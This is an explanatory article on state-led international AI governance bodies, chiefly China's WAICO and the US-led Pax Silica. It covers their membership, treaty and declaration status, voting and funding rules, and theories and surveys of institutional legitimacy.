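# State-led AI cooperation groups: their membership and legitimacy

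## What is a state-led AI cooperation group?

A state-led AI cooperation group is an international body on artificial intelligence that one government proposed and in which that government has the most influence, whether through funding, hosting, staffing or setting the agenda. That government is the group's lead state. Two such groups stand out in 2026. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 states, including Russia, signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. In December 2025, the United States began Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips, that leaves out China.

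Calling a group "state-led" implies neither approval nor criticism. Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, introduced Pax Silica as a "United States–led strategic initiative" when it hosted Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge. By contrast, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO as a step "to practice multilateralism", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, called it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A body can be multilateral in form and still be led by one state. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, grants that WAICO is multilateral but calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state, China".

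Having a powerful member does not make a group state-led. The United States has the largest economy in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but the G7 presidency rotates and no single government steers the work. Influence is also harder to establish than authorship. Anyone can look up who proposed WAICO, but who will fill its secretariat and pay most of its bills will only become clear once it has staff and a budget.

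### Neighbouring kinds of body

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the political scientist John Ruggie in defining multilateralism as three or more states coordinating their relations under general principles that set proper conduct for a whole class of actions. A bilateral deal doesn't meet this definition. If two governments agree on the sale of AI chips, their terms apply only to each other, and a third government can get quite different ones. A state-led group has at least three members and some aims or rules common to them all.

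It also differs from a universal UN body, which gets its mandate from an organ where every UN member has a vote. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in this way in August 2025. WAICO is also open to all states, but it rests on a separate treaty with its own members and is not part of the UN. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. His presence gave WAICO some standing but no UN mandate.

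In a regional body, such as the African Union or the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, membership follows from geography, and AI is one subject among many. A summit series is looser than a regional body. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host has something like a lead state's influence over the agenda for some months and then hands it on, so the boundary between a summit series and a state-led group is a little blurry. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), which codes fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments by their lead, membership and aims, lists Britain as the lead of the Bletchley meeting.

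### Who may join

The condition that a state must meet to join a body is its entry rule. There are five common ones:

- **Shared values.** The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, ties membership to human rights and democratic values.
- **Capacity.** Guey and colleagues put the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, in this class.
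- **Region.** The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is for African states.
- **Invitation.** American officials approach governments that they want in Pax Silica. The European Commission, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), wrote of "trusted allies and partners".
- **Statehood.** WAICO's treaty sets no criteria beyond being a state, although its Council approves each application.

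The capacity example, the OECD, is the weakest. Guey and colleagues themselves elsewhere group the OECD principles with texts that tie AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the OECD considers whether a candidate is like-minded. Groups often mix entry criteria. Pax Silica's invitations, for instance, seem to depend on both political trust and what a country can add to the supply chain.

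The entry rule matters because it tends to go with a body's purpose. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored how much weight each of their fifteen cases gives to several families of principles. They then built an index by adding the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. All four bodies that screen members by values scored between −1 and −1.5. The four that are open to every state scored between 0 (the new UN panel and dialogue) and +2 (WAICO).

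Some of this pattern may come from the method. The researchers chose fifteen prominent cases out of more than a hundred, and their index counts openness on the same side as development, so a body may score higher just for saying it is open to new members. They also coded WAICO from its founding statements, before there was a signed treaty. But the trade-off they describe is plausible even without the index, because a group of like-minded states can agree on more but has fewer members, while a body that takes everyone has to limit its common commitments to what everyone will accept.

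### Treaties and declarations

WAICO and Pax Silica also differ in legal form, and news reports that count "members" of each can hide the difference.

WAICO rests on a treaty, a written agreement by which states intend to create legal rights and duties. A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, first signing it and then ratifying it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that where a treaty calls for ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to proceed toward ratification. It also obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

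Ratification is the second step, by which the state consents to be bound. The time between signing and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, with the same legal effect, and a state that did not sign can often accede later. The treaty binds only the states that have consented, and only once it enters into force, which typically happens when a fixed number of states have consented.

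WAICO was partway through this process in November 2026. After the 29 signatures of 16 July, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, through the Standing Committee of its legislature, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A legislature's vote is only the domestic half of ratification. For a treaty with many parties, the international half normally comes when the state files a formal document with the treaty's depositary. The agreement needs three ratifications, Magliveras notes, so China's alone could not bring it into force, and 38 is the number of states that had declared an intent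 to join.

Pax Silica is based on a declaration. According to the Treaty Collection, states often choose that word to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create binding obligations. But a declaration is a treaty if its parties intended to bind themselves, as Britain and China did in their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. Pax Silica's parties had no such intention, so there is nothing to ratify, and a government joins on the day its official signs.

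This lets membership grow quickly. Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. ITIF separately counts the 35 countries that signed a statement on AI opportunity. The two are easy to confuse, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported the 35 signatures as an expansion of Pax Silica itself. In November, a smaller group of ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

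A treaty can also create an organisation with its own institutions. WAICO's treaty provides for a Council that takes decisions, a Secretariat and annual contributions from members, whereas the US State Department coordinates Pax Silica. Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutions in June 2026, but the treaty was signed a month later, so that score is now out of date, at least on paper.

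WAICO does not necessarily regulate AI more strictly than Pax Silica does. The articles Magliveras discusses cover its purposes, organs, voting and finances. States that ratify take on duties such as paying their contributions, but nothing in his account limits what an AI developer may build. WAICO might adopt binding rules later, but for now its binding provisions mostly concern the organisation itself.

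### A crowded field

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, in which several overlapping international bodies work on one subject and none ranks above the others. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier inventory of the AI regime complex that found more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function. Yet only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant of these efforts, as Natorski points out.

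Scholars disagree about how bad this fragmentation is. One line of research that Guey and colleagues discuss finds that it has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. Overlap mainly gives governments more choice. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica, and no higher authority could tell it to pick one.

The table lists the main bodies in the order they began. A single country in the "Lead" column marks a state-led project, though not all of these became standing groups.

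| Begun | Body | Lead | Main events to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 | Code of conduct for AI developers, October 2023 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Statement of principles; forerunner of WAICO |
| November 2023 | AI summit series | Host of each meeting, first Britain | Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi |
| July 2024 | African Union Continental AI Strategy | African Union | Regional strategy centred on development |
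| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe | Treaty on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | United States | First meeting of government AI testing bodies |
| July 2025 | BRICS statement on AI governance | BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others) | Joint statement by the group's leaders |
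| July 2025 | WAICO | China | Treaty signed July 2026; China's approval November 2026 |
| August 2025 | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | United Nations | First session of the Dialogue, July 2026 |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | United States | 25 signatories by August 2026; San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |

Guey and colleagues read WAICO as a case of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. Their fifteen cases omit Pax Silica, the newest American project, although it was six months old when they wrote. The omission matters because Pax Silica focuses on supply chains and trusted partners, and much less on the rights and safety that the older Western bodies in their sample emphasise.

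### Frontier AI and the states that host it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 no longer does. As of late 2026, American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some months behind but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

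Governments mostly do not build frontier AI systems themselves. An international group of governments can reach a developer only through a state with legal power over it, usually the one where the company has its headquarters and engineers. A state can also have more indirect leverage through something the developer needs, such as chips, energy or access to a market. For rules on how companies train and test frontier models, it matters a great deal whether the group includes the United States and China, and less whether it has 30 members or 130.

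The groups open to the most states often don't include the countries where the leading AI developers are based. WAICO admits any state and had 38 founding members by November 2026, but the United States is not one of them, so the companies with the strongest models are outside it. Pax Silica, which states join by invitation, includes the United States but not China, and had fewer signatories at the last count. Among the fifteen cases of Guey and colleagues, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States also leads, has the narrowest membership. The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, where every state has a seat, but Magliveras argues that the current UN initiatives on AI cannot produce binding law. No body in the table combines a wide membership, both of the countries where frontier developers are based, and the power to bind them.

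## What makes an international body legitimate?

No existing AI body can both include everyone and bind them, so supporters of any such body have to explain why others should accept its decisions. This is a question of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right.

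A survey can measure whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but only an argument can establish that right, and people's beliefs may be mistaken. Scholars often treat the lack of democracy in world politics as a serious problem. Yet Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* surveyed around 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021 and found that most do not see global governance as highly undemocratic. The scholars may still be right, but public belief matters because an institution that few people believe in will have trouble raising money and getting governments to comply.

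Legitimacy is also different from usefulness. A government recognises an international body's authority when it votes against a rule on testing AI models but follows it anyway because the right body made it in the right way. Buchanan and Keohane say that such a government has a "content-independent" reason to comply, like a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules and does so whether or not each one seems sensible. A government that follows a rule only because it would have chosen the same one itself is not recognising anyone's authority.

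They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which issue rules and penalise those who break them. WAICO and Pax Silica have done little of this so far, and a body that only runs training courses has little need for a right to rule. The more a body imposes on people, including people outside it, the more justification it needs. An agreement among a few states about who may buy advanced chips could impose a lot on a country that never signed it.

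### Participation, procedure and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds on which the European Union could claim legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, directly or through representatives who respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve problems and serve the common good. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, adds "throughput" or procedural legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It covers how efficiently officials work, whether they are accountable, how much they disclose, and how open they are to people and groups with a stake in the decision.

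Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept a policy they had little say in if it works well, or one that works badly if they had a large part in choosing it. Good procedure can't make up for missing participation or bad results, but bad procedure can damage both input and output legitimacy. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union, and gave opponents another reason to call the EU undemocratic.

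She also distinguishes efficient administration from effective policy. An AI body's secretariat could admit members quickly and hold its annual meetings on time without making any AI system safer.

Schmidt's scheme needs some adjustment for bodies like WAICO. EU citizens elect a parliament, whereas in most international organisations only governments have seats. Input legitimacy in those organisations depends on which governments have a say and whether those governments represent their people.

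### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, start from the problem of agreeing on an institution. Governments can agree that the world needs one for trade, or for AI, and still disagree about its design, because every design suits some of them better than others. To settle on one, governments need a standard that people with different moral views can share. It has to be lower than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress toward justice itself needs working institutions.

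Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. The first is state consent, under which a body is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal steps. They object that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such governments lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent can't confer it.

Counting only the consent of democracies is a better standard but still not enough. A poor democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Voters also have little control over international officials, because so many steps of delegation separate them. And democratic governments may neglect foreigners whom their decisions harm, because they answer to their own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane keep part of this standard, presuming that a body is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent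 to it.

Global democracy, in which everyone would have an equal say, is not feasible. No worldwide political community exists to sustain it, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones.

Their own "Complex Standard" has three parts. One is the continuing consent of democratic states. Another is a set of three conditions on conduct:

- The body does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
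- It provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Its behaviour does not depart grossly from its own stated procedures and goals.

A body's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. A body that fails one can still be legitimate, for instance if it protects people from something terrible and nothing better is available.

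Finally, the institution has to publish reliable facts about its work, give public reasons for controversial decisions, and let outsiders challenge even whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong. An outsider would find it hard to judge whether an AI body has reduced the risk of an accident, but fairly easy to notice that it doesn't answer questions.

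The standard already includes the objection that an undemocratic state's consent is weak evidence of what its people want. That objection applies to WAICO, whose founding members include China, Russia and Iran. It also creates a problem for the standard, because if only democratic consent counts, more than a billion people in China have no voice through their government. Buchanan and Keohane would have independent organisations and experts across borders speak up for neglected interests. But such groups are weakest where governments suppress them, and Chinese citizens did not choose the foreign campaigners who speak for them.

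Consent from an undemocratic government is still worth having for other reasons. It legally binds whoever controls the territory, and perhaps the data centres, and that is most of what the other side wants from an arms control treaty. Democratic governments can also give consent with little democratic input, as when they join Pax Silica, which requires no vote in parliament.

### Leaving out a great power, or starting with a few

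One common argument is that a body loses its legitimacy if it excludes a major power. On this view, it would lack input legitimacy, because people should have a say in rules that affect them, and output legitimacy, because an AI developer in the excluded country could cause harm everywhere whatever the members agree. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), an opinion piece, cites civil aviation, which it says became the safest form of transport because governments built its rules together from 1944 onward, through the organisation now known as ICAO. However, the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, which weakens the example.

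Buchanan and Keohane give the best argument against requiring every state's consent, which they write would mean "giving a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Even a democracy's opposition need not count against a body's legitimacy. For example, if states set up an institution to restrain unjust wars, it does not become illegitimate because a country waging one objects.

This reply works well against a state that refuses to join, or whose conduct the body exists to restrain, but less well when the members exclude a state that would accept the same terms as everyone else. Under Buchanan and Keohane's own condition on benefits, that exclusion counts against the body if including the state was feasible and would have made the body much more effective.

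A rule can reach frontier developers without the participation of weaker states, but leaving these states out makes it more likely that the rule will overlook harms that matter to them. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania have had little part in making the AI rules spreading around the world, and that these rules may not fit their circumstances. For example, the African Union's AI strategy lists electronic waste and the strain data centres put on water supplies among the main risks, and it sorts risks differently from the EU's AI Act.

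The opposing argument is that a small, capable group may act first. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the AI summits into two tracks. The first, on governing the most advanced AI, would bring together leading AI countries and companies. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, legal power over developers, expertise or regulation. The second would let a wider set of countries discuss how AI can serve the public. Velasco and colleagues want to keep the first track narrow because they worry that a broad agenda would entangle frontier AI in disputes over matters such as social media. Both the United States and China would presumably qualify for the first track, so the proposal supports a small group but not one limited to allies.

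A capable group is not neutral, because its members have the most to gain from frontier AI and would bear most of the burden of strict rules. In the proposal by Velasco and colleagues, the core countries would also choose the hosts and control the steering committee. The other countries could only take part in a discussion whose agenda the host sets. Early rules can also become defaults. Okolo and Raji describe how EU standards spread to countries that had no part in writing them.

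Acting first therefore seems defensible if the members bind themselves before they bind anyone else, publish what a newcomer must do to join, and reopen the rules once others can take part. Buchanan and Keohane add a reason to go ahead, which is that powerful states generally threaten weak ones less inside institutions than outside them.

### What people accept

Experiments can show what changes people's beliefs about international bodies. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a one-sentence description of a good quality of the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), such as holding its meetings in public, while a control group read no description. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation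 from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the averages with the control group's.

All six qualities tested in the experiment raised confidence. Supporting democracy within countries had the largest effect, at 0.528 points, followed by open meetings at 0.425. Solving problems effectively added 0.368 points, and giving members an equal say had the smallest effect, at 0.256. The results varied by subject, and none of the effects was statistically significant for the UN's work on climate change. These are modest shifts from a single sentence, but they suggest that procedure matters to people in its own right. They don't refute Schmidt, because participants didn't have to weigh good procedure against bad results. *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a chapter on related experiments, likewise reports that information about procedure and performance influences people more than information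 about how much power a body has or what it is for.

The evidence on dominance is more relevant to state-led groups. Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States or Russia a special say. In an experiment reported in *At What Cost?*, Brutger found that American liberals also dislike American dominance of international organisations because it makes the organisations seem less fair.

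Research on AI points in a similar direction. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports preliminary results from a mid-2024 survey of 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents chose between invented international agreements that varied in the number of participating countries (40, 80, 120 or 160) and in who led the drafting (the United Nations, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together). They preferred agreements with broad participation, UN leadership and some means of enforcement.

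People like the UN best among possible leaders, but that doesn't mean they want AI rules made internationally. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents chose international regulation about 3 percentage points more often than national regulation, a much smaller gap than the 12 points by which they favoured safety over innovation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, although their government had proposed WAICO five months earlier. Those positions don't conflict, because WAICO isn't a regulator, but a government's enthusiasm for an international body is weak evidence that its people share it.

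Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between a social elite and everyone else in their views on national versus international rules, although elites might be expected to favour international bodies more. The elite, defined as people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs, put less weight on safety. The diplomats and ministers who decide whether to join such bodies may think differently from this group.

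Neither of the two main lead states, the United States and China, is widely trusted to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), people in 25 countries trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. A median of 37% trusted the United States to do so effectively, and 27% trusted China. The survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries and two further samples in the United States, according to IT-Online. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trust their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. A body that either country visibly runs will therefore start at a disadvantage with the other's citizens.

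Rivalry with China also affects whom Americans want to run advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, and 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10. Asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked a specific arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. In the paper's statistical model, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and each extra point of importance given to oversight went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Americans might therefore support an international body if they see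 it as a safety measure but resist it if they see it as a concession to China.

### Five states against 150

Suppose one group of five states has 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and 25% of the world's people. A second group of 150 states has 5% of the computing power and 65% of the people, and other countries have the rest. Each group considers requiring companies to pass an outside safety test before releasing a very powerful model.

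The five states have far more computing power in their territory. Even if the operators of only a tenth of it complied, the five's rule would cover 9% of the world total, nearly twice what the 150 could cover with perfect compliance.

The five states might not adopt the rule. Suppose it costs their developers 40 units of money and prevents 100 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. The world would be 60 units better off, but only 25 units of that harm would fall on people in the five states, so their governments will reject the rule if they count only their own citizens. The 150 would gain 65 units and pay nothing, so they would support it, but they have no power over the developers. They would also support a rule that prevented the same harm but cost the five 120 units, which would leave the world 20 units worse off.

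So participation affects results as well as fairness, because it changes which costs and harms the decision-makers count. How much it matters depends on where the harm falls. If more than 40 of the 100 units of harm fell inside the five states, their governments would adopt the rule out of self-interest, and the case for letting them act alone would be much stronger.

In the original case, the five may still require their own developers to undergo tests immediately. A government doesn't need foreign permission to regulate companies on its territory, and stricter tests there do little harm to anyone else. The five have a much weaker claim to decide alone how much risk everyone should live with, or which other countries may buy advanced chips. The 150 can regulate AI products sold in their own markets and can fairly demand a hearing on the risks, but they could not govern frontier AI by voting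 among themselves. Probably the best available arrangement is that the five act but must answer to the 150 by publishing test results, giving reasons for the limits they set and responding to challenges.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for judging a state-led group, whether China or the United States leads it. Neither Schmidt nor Buchanan and Keohane treat independence from a lead state as a separate test, but two examples in Buchanan and Keohane show why it should be one. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. They also cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who showed that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. Giving members equal formal votes would not prevent either problem.

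A group can do well on one test and badly on another. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because orderly procedures can't make up for a lack of results. The more a group imposes on others, the better it should do on all five tests.

1. Who has a say? This covers which states can join and vote, whether their governments answer to their own people, and whether the countries that bear the risks have a voice.
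2. How does the group make decisions? Its rules should be public and apply equally to all members, and it should give reasons for what it decides.
3. How independent is it from the lead state? The hard case is a decision that the lead state opposes: could the other members take it and carry it out, given who provides the money, the headquarters and the staff?
4. What results does it achieve? For frontier AI, the main thing is whether developers behave differently because the group exists, and whether a feasible alternative would do much better.
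5. Does it answer to outsiders? Researchers, journalists and governments that are not members should be able to get information, challenge a decision and receive a reply.

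## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and how much of it does China control?

China took WAICO from a speech to a signed treaty in just under a year. But the treaty, as Magliveras describes it, gives China no veto, so on paper the other members could outvote China on any question. Concerns about Chinese control are mostly about things a vote can't easily change, such as who pays for the staff and whose AI systems the members use.

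### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government had provisionally chosen Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces the ideas behind WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. It highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for each state's sovereignty in deploying AI, and the development of AI as a global public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. SESEC thinks WAICO came out of a long Chinese effort to build an alternative to the existing rules.

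On the day Li spoke, China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its thirteen points concern spreading the technology, for example through digital infrastructure, data sharing, open-source software and help for poorer countries. One point, on safety, calls for risk testing and sharing information about threats. Another calls for governments to work on technical standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The plan is not binding and is not WAICO's charter, but it is a good early guide to what China wanted from international cooperation on AI.

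Early descriptions of the new body also put standards first. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was saying instead that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, in remarks carried by Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). This may only be a change of presentation, since it is easier to persuade governments to accept training than rules, and the treaty still includes work on standards.

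In the months between, China's leaders promoted the idea abroad. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists President Xi Jinping's attendance at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025 as one of the steps towards WAICO. In June 2026 the government said it was speeding up preparations, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July. It is unclear how much the other governments changed the text before signing.

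### What WAICO is for

Article 2 of the agreement sets out four purposes, which Magliveras summarises in his commentary. WAICO is to develop AI in a human-centred way, expand international cooperation under fair and non-discriminatory conditions, make AI more accessible to countries that lack it, and address the risks collectively. Article 3 then lists six functions:

- to run a platform that matches members' demand for AI with supply from other members;
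- to help members build up their own skills and capacity;
- to align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and make systems interoperable;
- to support scientific cooperation and an open-source ecosystem;
- to promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process;
- to cooperate with other international organisations.

None of the six requires WAICO to inspect a developer or test a model. The third is the most ambitious because it could in principle cover anything from file formats to safety rules.

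Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This keeps the organisation out of arguments about autonomous weapons, but the limit is hard to apply to general-purpose models, since an army can download the same open-weight model as a hospital.

### Council, Secretariat and votes

WAICO's Council consists of its member states, and the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement doesn't define the chair's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and SESEC notes that it can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC's description doesn't mention researchers or civil society groups, which is a poor start for accountability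 to outsiders, although a working group might still consult them.

Under Article 7, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend for a meeting to be valid. A single member that objects can therefore delay a decision but can't block it. The table shows the numbers for Councils of different sizes, assuming each member has one vote and nobody abstains.

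| Members | Needed to hold a meeting | Votes to pass at the smallest valid meeting | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

If all 38 founding members ratified and attended, China would need support from 12 other members to block a proposal and from 25 to pass one.

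Two of these figures differ from Magliveras's. He writes that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. He also warns that a single vote could be enough in a Council of three, but that could happen only if the second member present abstained and the rules did not count an abstention as a vote.

The requirement to exhaust every effort to agree before voting could matter more than the two-thirds threshold, because somebody has to judge when further talk is pointless. A chair with that power could keep an unwelcome proposal in negotiation for years, or push a popular one to an early vote. The rules of procedure will therefore strongly affect how much the two-thirds rule protects members that disagree with China.

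### Money

Under Article 9, the Council will set members' annual contributions according to each country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. It can also consider a country's development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes plus a special one for the least developed countries. Its top class pays 50 units and the special class pays half a unit.

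If WAICO copied these classes, with China in the top one and the other 37 founding members paying an average of 3 units each, China would pay 50 of the 161 units, or about 31% of the regular budget. That would be a large share, but the organisation could probably survive a dispute with China.

Income beyond members' assessed contributions could make WAICO more dependent on China. The treaty allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort or restrict the organisation's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. If he is right, it is unclear on what terms China could pay more than its assessed share. Chinese companies could contribute under either reading.

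An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposes funding principles for any international AI organisation. One is that it should be able to perform its core functions even if donors withdrew all their voluntary contributions. Another is that it should have formal policies for earmarked gifts, which donors give for a particular use. WAICO's rule against distortion partly meets the second principle, but a gift can change what an organisation does without breaking such a rule. If a donor pays generously for training and nobody pays for safety research, only the training will happen, even though both are within WAICO's purposes. Nobody can yet tell whether WAICO meets the first principle, because it doesn't have a budget.

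### Joining, leaving and changing the rules

The treaty sets no criteria for joining, so the Council has no listed grounds for rejecting an applicant. But going by Magliveras' account, nothing obliges it to give reasons for a rejection. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice under Article 17 and still pay the contributions it owes.

Magliveras does not discuss amendment, legal immunities or dispute settlement, all of which affect control. If amending the treaty required every member's agreement, China could block any change to WAICO's design. Immunities determine whether WAICO officials in Shanghai can work without fear of the local courts and police. A dispute clause determines whether a member that believes WAICO has broken its own rules can complain to someone other than the Council.

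### Two ratifications out of three

China approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 18 November, Russia's government published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). That instruction suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's formal documents and counts the ratifications. Under treaty law a depositary must act impartially, so the role gives China little power.

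China and Russia are the only states known to have approved the WAICO agreement, so in early December 2026 it probably still needed one more ratification to enter into force. Until a third state ratifies it, WAICO has founding members and a host city but no Council that can lawfully make decisions.

Three ratifications is a very low threshold for a body that calls itself a world organisation. The constitution of the World Health Organization needed 26 UN members to ratify it. A low threshold allows an early start, and Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI is developing too fast for governance to wait. It praises China for approving the treaty in under four months.

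The drawback is that a few early members could shape the organisation for everyone else. The first Council will have to adopt rules of procedure, financial regulations and a scale of contributions. A government that has signed but not ratified would not normally have a vote on these. In a Council of three, China and Russia could pass them all over the third member's objection. Later members could reopen these decisions, but they would need two-thirds of the votes, and by then the staff would already be working under the old rules.

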